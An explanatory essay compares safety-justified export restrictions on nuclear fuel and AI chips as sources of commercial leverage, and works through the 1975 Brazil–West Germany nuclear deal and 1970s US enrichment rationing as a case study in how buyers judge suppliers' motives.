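# Safety-Justified Supply Restrictions as Commercial Leverage: Nuclear Fuel and AI Chips

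## What suppliers of nuclear fuel and AI chips can withhold

A safety-justified supply restriction is a government limit on the sale of a dangerous technology, meant to keep it from people who might use it to do catastrophic harm. The United States has restricted nuclear exports for this reason since the 1940s. Since October 2022 it has also restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and some people who want tighter chip controls take the nuclear trade as their model.

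Governments that restrict nuclear fuel or AI chips usually want to sell them too, and they want other things from the buying countries, such as an alliance or a trade concession. A buyer therefore has reason to question a supplier's motives, as well as its reliability, meaning how likely it is to deliver what it promised on the agreed terms. A supplier's motives are not a sure guide to its reliability. One that cares only about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons may cancel a contract when its fears grow, while one that openly uses its position to make money may deliver on time for thirty years.

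### How one plant can make fuel or bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form of the element that most reactors run on. Enrichment raises that share. Gaseous diffusion plants, the standard type until the 1970s, turn uranium into a gas and pump it through a long series of stages, each of which enriches it slightly. Centrifuge plants enrich the gas by spinning it. In 1975 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, put the share at 2 to 3 per cent for ordinary reactor fuel and more than 90 per cent for weapons.

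Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 comes at the low end of the range. Customers buy enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of splitting uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. Physicists give each kilogram with a uranium-235 share of x the value (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the uranium fed in. If the waste contains 0.2 per cent uranium-235, making a kilogram of 3 per cent fuel from natural uranium takes about 4.3 SWU, and making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 227. An operator who starts from 3 per cent fuel and returns the leftover uranium at natural concentration needs only about 59 SWU per kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, because roughly three quarters of the work was already done in making the fuel.

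A country that can enrich fuel for its own reactors is most of the way to having the material for a bomb. A large reactor needs about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. With the same amount of work, a plant rearranged for the purpose could produce about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the rough amount for one weapon, so this would be enough for about fifteen.

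Reprocessing is another route to material that can be used in fuel or weapons. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant separates that plutonium chemically from the used fuel. Buyers have legitimate reasons to want it. Countries with few energy resources of their own, including Japan, argue that reprocessing makes them less dependent on foreign energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress. In the 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American enrichment plants, thought that recycled plutonium could free enough enrichment capacity for another 44,000 megawatts of power stations.

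In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that military use of atomic energy "depends, in large part, upon the same methods and processes" as industrial use. According to the Congressional Research Service, most specialists regard obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in building a weapon. A nuclear supplier can refuse to sell reactors or fuel, or it can sell fuel and keep the enrichment technology secret. It can also sell fuel but keep a consent right, which lets it approve or refuse what the buyer later does with the material, including reprocessing.

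When suppliers do sell, they rely on safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, dates the first IAEA safeguards agreement, with Canada, to 1959. Operators declare how much material they hold, and inspectors check the declarations. In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications, operated 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, verified 26,000 seals and collected 600 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of material a state did not declare.

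As of 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, no country that had comprehensive safeguards and was in good standing with the IAEA had used its declared plants to make bomb material. But safeguards can only detect misuse. A government that already owns an enrichment plant could expel the inspectors and start making weapons material within weeks or months, so suppliers have mostly refused to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to customers that accept every inspection.

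### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The other 186 promise not to acquire them, and under Article III they accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, including any it built without foreign help. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

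In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a promise of disarmament talks and a guarantee about civil technology. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It does not list permitted technologies. The Congressional Research Service reads the treaty as leaving parties the right to make their own fuel, and many buyers have insisted on that reading.

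A state may lawfully build an enrichment plant, but no other country is obliged to sell it one. Suppliers have therefore set their own terms, which often go further than the treaty does. The argument for accepting those terms is that a country that can always buy fuel at a fair price has little reason to spend billions on its own plant. Reliable supply is thus part of nonproliferation policy, because countries that give up enrichment have to trust suppliers to deliver.

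### Who makes AI chips, and how an export licence works

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres built from them. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of these chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. It depends on the Dutch firm ASML for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names Samsung and Intel as the only other makers of the most advanced class of chips as of 2023.

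*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. The sensitive industrial goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the chip chain have between one and three. Those firms are in the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield estimates that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

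An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues these licences for AI chips. The seller first works out how BIS classifies the product. Chips above certain performance thresholds fall under control number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The destination, the customer and the intended use then determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the seller applies, and BIS consults other departments and approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses. BIS can also announce in advance how it will treat a class of applications, for example with a presumption of denial. It has rewritten the chip rules repeatedly since 2022. US rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan because their manufacture uses American software and equipment.

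Before an American company can export a reactor, US law requires an agreement for cooperation between the two governments, called a 123 agreement after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. This gives the buyer a negotiated text with commitments on both sides. Most chip buyers have no such agreement and no equivalent of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they depend on whatever licensing rules are in force.

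A licence also controls little after delivery. Ansari points out that the chip controls assume an ability to check who uses the chips after the sale, to notice when they move on through third countries, and to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The controls don't provide any of these abilities.

### Safety, commerce and diplomacy

The US government officially justifies its chip controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and does not generally call them AI safety measures. The term "safety-justified" still fits the part of the justification that concerns catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and it fits nuclear controls for the same reason. But the official grounds also cover other aims. Slowing the modernisation of a rival's army counts as national security, and Belfield describes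 the controls' main aim as limiting the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build advanced AI chips. A bargain over something unrelated to AI can count as foreign policy.

A supplier may restrict supply for safety, commercial or diplomatic reasons, and one way to tell these apart is to ask what would make it lift the restriction. A supplier concerned with safety should lift it once the danger is under control, for instance when the buyer accepts inspections. A supplier with a commercial aim lifts it when the buyer signs an order or pays. A supplier with a diplomatic aim lifts it in return for a concession elsewhere, perhaps a military base or a change of allegiance. A supplier has mixed motives when it uses one restriction both for safety and for commercial or diplomatic gain.

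American policy has openly mixed security and commercial motives. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States concludes nuclear cooperation agreements to prevent proliferation, support the American nuclear industry, and improve relations with the other country. A control can also have mixed motives that nobody lists. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, the United States kept enrichment technology secret after 1954 partly because a national plant could give a country direct access to weapons material. It also understood that a country with such a plant would not need to buy American enrichment, and it wanted other countries to depend on it so that it could supervise their nuclear programmes.

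In this case the desire for influence served the safety aim, at least in part. A restriction with mixed motives can still be useful and sincere, but it is hard for a customer to know which motive is behind a particular refusal. A customer in Bonn or Tokyo would have faced the same refusal whether Washington was worried about nuclear weapons or about losing a market.

### How much leverage a cut-off gives

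Leverage is the influence a supplier has because a cut-off in supply would hurt the buyer more than the supplier. Its size is the buyer's loss minus the supplier's, for as long as the buyer lacks an alternative.

In 1975, the GAO reported that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year to replace its spent fuel. It also reported that the American government charged $42.10 per SWU, which made the enrichment bill about $4.2 million a year.

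The GAO did not estimate what an idle reactor would cost, but it can be roughly calculated. A reactor that runs 65 per cent of the time produces about 5.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner has to replace that electricity by burning oil at the mid-1970s price of about $12 a barrel, and a barrel gives some 600 kilowatt-hours, the fuel costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $114 million a year. The owner saves the cost of uranium and enrichment, which leaves a loss of around $100 million. The supplier loses at most $4.2 million in sales, and less if another customer is waiting, so its leverage is close to $100 million a year, more than twenty times the value of the contract.

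An idle plant costs its owner more than the enrichment bill once replacement power costs only about 0.07 cents more per kilowatt-hour than nuclear power, so the comparison holds even if the estimates are well off. Enrichment was a small part of the cost of a very expensive plant, but the plant could not run without it, and anyone who controls such an input has leverage over the whole plant.

The second part of the definition is time. Reactor fuel keeps well, so a utility with a year's supply in storage can delay the damage from a cutoff by a year. A second seller would remove most of the damage, but there were few in 1975, because the United States was almost the only exporter of enrichment. The GAO reported that building an enrichment plant took about eight years and cost an estimated $3 billion. That expense would not be justified to save a few million dollars a year on enrichment, but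 it could be justified as insurance for a national electricity supply, especially if several countries shared it.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most direct case for applying nuclear controls to AI. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They aim to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They reason that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of bomb material influences the yield of a weapon, and that chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects that officials can count.

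They would require every seller of high-end chips to apply to BIS for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported each resale or relocation. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, aided by tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, and would supervise the scrapping of old chips to prevent covert resale. They intend these measures to counter terrorists and small pariah states, and would handle rivalry between great powers by deterrence. They hope that China would guard its own chips for the same self-interested reasons.

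Belfield wants to copy the NPT as well as the inspections. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. Belfield concedes that critics would object, as they long have to the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not.

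The comparison between nuclear fuel and AI chips has several weak points that affect leverage. In 1975 the American government sold enrichment from plants it owned, whereas private firms sell AI chips. When a government refuses a licence, the company loses the sale, so the officials who impose the restriction do not bear most of its cost. The company has a strong reason to lobby for exceptions, and a foreign customer may trust Nvidia completely and still not know whether its next order will be approved.

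Chips are also hard to stockpile, Belfield argues, because each new generation makes the last one outdated within years or even months, whereas stored reactor fuel remains as useful as when it arrived. When shipments stop, a reactor eventually shuts down, but a data centre keeps running while its owner gradually falls behind competitors who still buy new chips. The ageing of chips is less reassuring for safety, because an old chip can still run a dangerous model and improved algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

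Nuclear fuel must be in the owner's reactor to be used, but a customer in one country can rent chips in another and never take delivery. A licensing system based on shipments can miss that customer altogether. Renting out computing power gives a supplier more leverage than selling chips, because the supplier can close an account in an afternoon. Some proposals would extend that leverage to chips already sold by fitting them with a mechanism for disabling them remotely. Ansari expects importing states to resist, and observes that the IAEA has never had the power to switch off a country's reactors remotely.

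Nuclear fuel and AI chips differ most in their ordinary use. Most demand for enriched uranium comes from power stations, and an order for 90 per cent material is itself a warning. An order for ten thousand AI chips may come from a bank, a hospital group, a university or a weapons laboratory, and it looks much the same in each case. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives this as a main reason to drop the nuclear model, noting that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy while AI has uses in nearly every sector. Mistakenly refusing to sell chips therefore does more economic damage than mistakenly refusing to sell enrichment plants, and buyers will more readily believe that the refusal protects someone's market.

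The commentary also argues that a cartel cannot withhold any AI input the way it can withhold enriched uranium, and cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Belfield finds the chip supply chain easier to monitor than the nuclear one. They disagree partly because they address different stages of supply. Belfield is right that very few firms can make the chips, which gives their governments great leverage over new sales. The commentary is more convincing on what happens after sale, because millions of small, non-radioactive chips are hard to track. How long the leverage will last is uncertain. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

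The nuclear record is still relevant. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that much of the analogy's usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being alike, since it can also show which policies are likely to fail. A comparison of leverage requires only that few can supply the good, that buyers cannot quickly replace it, and that the supplier says it restricts sales for everyone's protection. Buyers have doubted that claim since the beginning. One of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

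## How buyers judge a supplier's motive: Brazil in 1975

A buyer cannot observe a supplier's motive and has to infer it from conduct. Conduct is informative only when a supplier worried about weapons would act differently from one worried about sales. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the size of the change in the buyer's belief. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of supplier acts in a given way.

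A buyer might be 70 per cent confident that a supplier restricts sales mainly for safety and put the other 30 per cent on a commercial motive. The supplier then waives a restriction for a fee, which the buyer thinks a safety-minded supplier would do 5 per cent of the time and a commercial one 50 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 suppliers that looked the same beforehand, 700 would be safety-minded, and 35 of those would take the fee. Of the 300 commercial ones, 150 would take it. Only 35 of the 185 fee-takers are safety-minded, so the buyer's confidence should fall to about 19 per cent. The same calculation works for other conduct.

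| What the buyer sees (illustrative figures) | Chance if safety-minded | Chance if commercial | Belief in a safety motive, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier waives a restriction for a fee | 5% | 50% | 19% |
| Supplier gives up a profitable sale of its own | 60% | 10% | 93% |
| Supplier opposes a rival's sale | 80% | 90% | 67% |

When a supplier opposes a rival's sale, buyers learn little about the supplier's motive, because almost any commercially motivated supplier would oppose it, and so would most safety-minded ones if the sale was dangerous.

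How far an act should shift the buyer's judgement depends only on the ratio between its probabilities under the two motives. A waiver for a fee is ten times likelier from a commercial supplier, and a sacrificed sale is six times likelier from a safety-minded one, so on these figures one such waiver lowers the buyer's trust more than one sacrificed sale can restore it. If the buyer's estimate that a supplier was safety-minded had fallen to 19 per cent, it would rise to 58 per cent after the supplier gave up one profitable sale and to 89 per cent after a second, provided the buyer treated each as independent evidence. The same calculation applies whether the waiver concerns a reprocessing plant or a licence to export AI chips.

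Suppliers usually have mixed motives, so the two types are better understood as predictions of which motive will win when safety and money conflict. Brazil's 1975 dispute with the United States was about American reliability as well as American motives, and Brazilians often treated them as the same issue.

### What West Germany sold

Brazil and West Germany signed their nuclear agreement in Bonn on 27 June 1975. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts its value at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export in German history. Brazil, then a military dictatorship outside the NPT, could buy up to eight reactors by 1990 from Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a joint company of Siemens and AEG. *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976) valued the reactors at between $2 billion and $8 billion, depending on how many Brazil ordered. Five German banks would lend $1 billion for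 the first two at below-market rates. Joint companies would look for uranium in Brazil and make reactor parts there, and German institutions would train Brazilian staff. West Germany would gain access to Brazilian uranium.

The package also included an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. No supplier had previously provided a developing country with the complete fuel cycle, according to *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich 2014).

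Brazil wanted centrifuges for enrichment. West Germany shared its centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands through the company Urenco, and Bandarra reports that both partners vetoed the export. Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, found that by May 1974 Bonn had decided not to sell centrifuges but did not tell the Brazilians at once, probably in part because the news might have ended the talks. Bonn instead offered the jet nozzle process, which blows uranium gas, diluted with a lighter gas, around a tight curve so that the heavier molecules move towards the outside. The process existed only at pilot scale, and Nuclebrás, Brazil's new state nuclear company, would pay to develop it for industrial use.

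The jet nozzle used so much electricity that Peter Hermes, who led the negotiations for the German Foreign Office, thought it would be hard to use for weapons. South African scientists later adapted the technology to produce weapons-grade uranium.

West Germany obtained unusually strict safeguards in return. Brazil accepted IAEA inspection of everything the Germans supplied and of any later plant that used German know-how, and promised not to use any of it for explosives. But Brazil could still build plants with its own technology and keep inspectors out of them.

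### What Washington objected to

In March 1975 Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked West Germany to wait until the main supplier countries had agreed on common export rules. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records that on 21 March the German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, delivered a note declining further delay in view of "the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry". Iklé doubted that Brazil had an economic reason to reprocess fuel, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. He also pointed out that the United States had refused to let Iran store plutonium derived from American supplies, although Iran had joined the NPT and Brazil had not.

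Days later Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told von Staden that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was "very concerned" about proliferation, according to a State Department record, and asked again for a deferral. The State Department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that American officials then objected to the sale of the full fuel cycle and to the precedent it would set while suppliers were still negotiating. They conceded that the German terms already contained much of what the United States wanted. The terms lacked inspection of all Brazilian nuclear activities and a general promise never to acquire a nuclear explosive, both of which West Germany had asked Brazil for without success.

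In case Bonn went ahead anyway, the Americans suggested five more conditions, none of which would have brought an American company any business. German partners would keep part ownership of the enrichment and reprocessing plants and a technical presence in them. The agreement would define which later plants counted as using German technology. Enrichment equipment would produce only low-enriched uranium. West Germany would apply its own safeguards if the IAEA's ever lapsed, and would share control of the construction timetable.

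American companies had still lost a lot of business. Westinghouse was building Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1. A company spokesman said Westinghouse thought it "pretty well had that business locked up" for later orders until Washington stopped offering firm fuel contracts in mid-1974. Gall doubted the orders were that secure. In early 1975 the American engineering firm Bechtel offered Brazil reactors together with an enrichment plant. The State Department ruled out the enrichment technology, especially because Brazil had not signed the NPT.

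To a Brazilian, the American refusal to export an enrichment plant was weaker evidence of a safety motive than the table's second row, a supplier giving up a profitable sale, would suggest. The United States also sold enriched fuel and gained from customers who could not make their own. Suppose a safety-minded supplier would refuse to export an enrichment plant 90 per cent of the time and a fuel seller protecting its market would refuse 60 per cent of the time. On these illustrative figures, a buyer who was 70 per cent confident that the supplier was safety-minded would be only 78 per cent confident after the refusal.

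### What Brazilians and Germans made of it

Soon after the signing, John Crimmins, the US ambassador in Brasília, reported that most Brazilian commentary attributed the American objections to resentment at losing a lucrative contract and a wish to keep Brazil dependent (*Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*). Except in the most sophisticated circles, people who mentioned nonproliferation usually dismissed it as "a cover" for commercial and political aims. Crimmins found these feelings across the political spectrum. Some serious commentators accepted the logic of the American position but still denied that the United States had any right to limit Brazil's sovereignty.

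He also warned that General Electric and Westinghouse expected no main contracts in the eight-reactor programme. Because US companies had just lost that much business, a US objection was bound to look like the case in the third row of the table.

The Germans had the same suspicion. Hermes argued that if Bonn agreed to wait, it could lose the contract without helping nonproliferation, and that "the Americans would ultimately step in". Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher repeated such doubts to his Brazilian counterpart when they met to sign the agreement. Hilfrich thinks Germany's own commercial interest influenced its view of American motives, and the archives support his account of how strong that interest was.

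Bandarra writes that Germany wanted to strengthen Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's new coalition, win a larger share of the world reactor market, and make the jet nozzle commercially viable. The German government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs over fifteen years. According to Hermes, domestic demand accounted for only 40 per cent of the nuclear industry's business. The CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977) adds that the eight reactors made up half of the foreign orders German reactor makers had received since 1968, and that the government had invested $8 billion in the industry.

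Some German officials shared the American worry. Hellmuth Roth, a disarmament specialist in the Foreign Office, wrote in a memorandum before the signing that it was "self-delusion" to think the agreement served nonproliferation. Genscher suggested consultations, but they never took place, and the ministry later filed the memorandum as no longer urgent.

### The pressure of 1977

Jimmy Carter made the Brazilian deal an issue in his 1976 presidential campaign and proposed a moratorium that would stop deliveries even under signed contracts. While he waited to take office, the outgoing administration tried a quieter approach, which Patti and Spektor reconstruct from American and Brazilian records. On 28 December 1976 Seymour Rubin, a lawyer close to Carter, secretly met President Ernesto Geisel's chief of staff. He asked Brazil to suspend its purchase of enrichment and reprocessing technology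 in return for an American commitment to supply reactors and fuel. The chief of staff reacted favourably. In early January Geisel agreed to further talks on condition that they stayed secret, because he needed to keep hardliners in the army under control.

The secrecy lasted about a month. Joseph Nye, an incoming State Department official, told reporters off the record about negotiations to stop the German transfers in exchange for guaranteed American fuel. Vice President Walter Mondale went to Bonn and told Schmidt that the United States was "unalterably opposed" to any nuclear transfers to Brazil. The State Department then incorrectly announced in a press release that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate. In mid-February the Brazilians ended the talks.

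The meetings with West Germany in Washington that month went no better. Hermes called the offer of American fuel for Brazil unreliable, citing recent delivery delays, and then objected that it would compete with fuel Urenco was to supply. Schmidt told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance how many German jobs depended on the contract. Annoyed at a demand to respond within days to a coming statement by Carter, Schmidt approved the delivery of the plant blueprints to Brazil at the end of March, before Carter could make the statement.

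The pressure had some effect. In June 1977 Bonn announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants, and it quietly dropped a similar deal with Iran. But it exempted the Brazilian contract, and some historians give more credit for the June decision to France, which had also turned against such sales. French officials had concluded that reprocessing other countries' fuel for a fee was more profitable than selling them plants, so France's change of policy could also be seen as commercially motivated.

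### What Brazil got

Brazil ran short of money, and the two governments cut the programme back sharply at the end of the 1970s. KWU's Angra 2, the only reactor completed under the deal, began operating in 2000. The jet nozzle never became commercially viable.

In 1978 Geisel approved a separate enrichment programme outside all international inspection. Its aims included a home-grown enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives, according to the political scientist Dani Nedal in the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*. Nedal traces the programme to the restrictions on the German deal. The nozzle process was a poor substitute for centrifuges, and the safeguards limited what researchers could do with anything connected to the agreement, so Brazilian officials concluded that they could make real progress only in secret.

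How much of this Washington caused depends partly on who kept centrifuges out of the deal, and accounts differ. Nedal blames American opposition, while Bandarra stresses the British and Dutch veto. Patti and Spektor describe a German decision in May 1974, before American officials knew of the talks, as well as American pressure afterwards. The safest conclusion is that American pressure helped make the inspected route less attractive to a government that already had reasons to want an uninspected one.

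The United States also lost fuel business. Because of a 1978 nonproliferation law, it demanded inspection of all Brazilian nuclear facilities before it would refuel Angra 1, and Brazil eventually bought the fuel from KWU.

### Whether suspicion drove the decision

The dates do not fit well with the idea that Brazil turned to Germany because it had stopped believing its American supplier. Brazilian officials began talks with the Germans in February 1974, months before the Americans stopped guaranteeing fuel. Crimmins noted this at the time and could not say how much officials already set on a German deal had exaggerated American unreliability. The fuel dispute did speed up the talks, and Gall dates the intensive negotiations to the months after it.

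The suspicion also had older roots. In the late 1960s German officials offered Brazil a secret centrifuge plant. Brazil turned it down, and Paulo Nogueira Batista, the chief Brazilian nuclear negotiator, later said this was because the United States had threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric dams. Brazilians who knew of that episode are unlikely to have started from 70 per cent.

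Some Brazilian leaders also wanted nuclear explosives. The military government had committed itself in 1967 to keeping that option open, and it refused to sign the NPT partly for that reason. Crimmins thought that Brazil had in effect decided to acquire the capability, though not to build a device immediately. A government with that aim would call the American objections commercial whether or not it believed they were. Brazilian officials' public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they thought in private, just as a supplier's opposition to a rival's sale is weak evidence of the supplier's motive.

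The American concern was real. Washington blocked Bechtel's enrichment offer, and the five conditions it proposed dealt only with how the plants would be used. Governments with no reactor sales at stake in Brazil were also worried. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the agreement with Kissinger in July 1975, as a State Department *Editorial Note* records, and a British diplomat accused Bonn of acting in a "fairly irresponsible way". Patti and Spektor also found that American officials worried about the financial consequences if Brazil bought its enrichment elsewhere, so the Brazilians were right that a commercial motive existed but wrong that it was the main one.

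Public suspicion probably had less effect on the signing than on what followed. In April 1977 CIA analysts judged that Brazil would almost certainly not give up the technology in response to incentives or diplomatic pressure, above all because its leaders believed they could not appear to yield to the United States. By then most Brazilians would have seen a concession as surrender to a commercial rival.

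### Sincere and still unacceptable

The CIA reported in 1977 that many West Germans had first seen American objections to the contract as a "sanctimonious facade" for competing business interests, but that Schmidt and most of his officials now accepted that they reflected genuine moral concern. Schmidt remained partly suspicious, telling the Italian prime minister in 1978 that American industry and unions also had competitive motives. His government kept the contract even though it had largely come to believe the Americans were sincere.

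A restriction is legitimate when the people subject to it accept that it is justified and fairly applied. A sincere motive is only part of what they look for, and the objections Brazilians and Germans raised show what else they wanted.

The Brazilians wanted equal treatment. When an American delegation visited Brazil in late 1974, its hosts complained that Washington had not suspended similar fuel contracts with Egypt and Israel. The Americans replied that future deliveries would depend partly on how recipients behaved, which the Brazilians found disingenuous. Hermes told the Soviet ambassador that developing countries could not understand why nuclear-armed states denied them technology while failing to keep their own promises on disarmament. Warren Christopher, then a senior State Department official, answered the charge by saying that the United States would accept discrimination if it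 prevented a nuclear catastrophe. That answer is defensible if the danger is great enough, but it means accepting that the people who bear the restriction will find it unfair.

Brazilian officials also wanted a say in decisions about nuclear exports. The supplier governments wrote their export rules in private meetings in London, and the Brazilians came to see the group as a cartel. Brazil asked to join but was not invited. When the United States pressed West Germany to cancel the agreement without including Brazil in the talks, the Brazilians were furious, and they might have been even if they had thought the request reasonable.

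Schmidt cared a good deal about tone. "You have to accept national pride before you start a conversation," he told the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, who shared Carter's view of nuclear exports. Genscher based his case on the signed contract and called the American approach "technological colonialism". Some of this was self-serving, since West Germany had 12 billion marks at stake and gained by presenting Brazil's rights as a matter of principle. French officials made the same criticism and told Bonn that banning such exports was not discrimination.

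### What Washington could have done to be believed

The commercial explanation remained plausible because American firms stood to gain if the German deal collapsed. Washington could have removed that gain by promising that no American company would take any order KWU lost by dropping the enrichment and reprocessing plants. A commercially minded government would rarely have made such a pledge, because it would have denied Westinghouse and General Electric a real chance of business. The pledge would also have addressed Hermes's fear that the Americans would step in.

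In December 1976, Washington asked Brazil to suspend the German technology and offered American reactors and fuel in return. The officials who designed the offer meant to leave nobody at an economic disadvantage, but a German reactor maker could reasonably see it as a competitor's bid. The CIA judged that losing only the two sensitive plants would cost West Germany little, because the money was in the reactors. An offer that left all eight reactors with KWU and had Urenco supply the fuel would have required West Germany to give up much less.

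Fuel assurances also came too late. In late 1976, Charles Robinson suggested in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Robinson)* that the sensitive transfers be deferred while West Germany and Brazil discussed guaranteed fuel with the United States. More than two years earlier, Washington had told Brazil it could not promise fuel for its future reactors. American diplomats had assured the Brazilians in August 1974 that they would find the fuel somehow, but nobody in Washington could make the commitment.

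Brazil also heard different things from different Americans. In June 1975, after hostile press coverage of the deal, Kissinger told his staff "We are not a nonproliferation agency", and he later apologised to the Brazilians. The next month his officials wanted to remind both governments of the American position, because people were portraying the United States as having approved the sale, but a State Department memorandum shows that he rejected the idea. In February 1976 he assured Brazil that he supported the safeguards agreement that allowed the deal to proceed. Less than a year later, Mondale was in Bonn opposing the deal. Cleary compares this case with Iran, South Korea and Pakistan in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, and gives Washington's inconsistency in prioritising nonproliferation as one of two main reasons for a mixed record.

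Senator Abraham Ribicoff made a more radical proposal in *Market-sharing approach to the world nuclear sales problem*. He wanted the supplier countries to share out reactor sales so that none of them had to add an enrichment or reprocessing plant to win a contract. This addressed a real difficulty, because restraint by any one supplier looked expensive and useless. Hermes thought the Americans would take the business if Germany held back, and Kissinger feared that France would. A shared market would have eased the suppliers' suspicion of each other, but it would also have confirmed Brazil's belief that it faced a cartel.

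None of these steps would have removed the wish for an explosives option, and Cleary also attributes the mixed record to deeper trends, which usually influence such decisions more than American diplomacy does. The secret talks are the best evidence that something could still have changed. Geisel faced 45 per cent inflation, feared that Bonn might abandon him, and was willing to discuss a moratorium as long as it stayed secret. A credible American promise might have won a delay from him. It would have had a better chance in Bonn, where Schmidt wanted the reactor orders and had no interest in a Brazilian bomb.

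## Rationed uranium in 1974 and Europe's own enrichment plants

In the summer of 1974, the United States could not promise fuel for Brazil's future reactors because customers had asked for more uranium enrichment than its plants could provide. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the three plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. After years of telling every customer that it would treat them all alike, the AEC had to choose whom to supply.

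### The contract terms of May 1973

Until the end of 1972 the AEC sold enrichment mainly under requirements contracts, in which it agreed to supply whatever a particular reactor needed. A utility whose reactor was late could take less fuel, or none, with about a year's notice. The fixed-commitment contracts that replaced these in 1973 moved most of the risk to the customer. A utility now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, order for at least ten years and make an advance payment. It would lose that payment if it pulled out early, and pay more if it pulled out later.

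An enrichment plant took roughly eight years to build, and the AEC expected to need many more of them. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986) reports that the AEC forecast 1,200,000 megawatts of American nuclear power by 2000, and that official demand forecasts of the period turned out to be wrong by a factor of about ten. The AEC did not want to build the new plants itself and hoped that private companies would. Those companies would need long, firm contracts before anyone lent them the money.

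As part of the changeover, the AEC required utilities that wanted their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 to sign contracts by 30 June 1974. It was not taking orders for later years. A utility that might want a reactor by 1982 had good reason to sign, even if it had not decided to build one.

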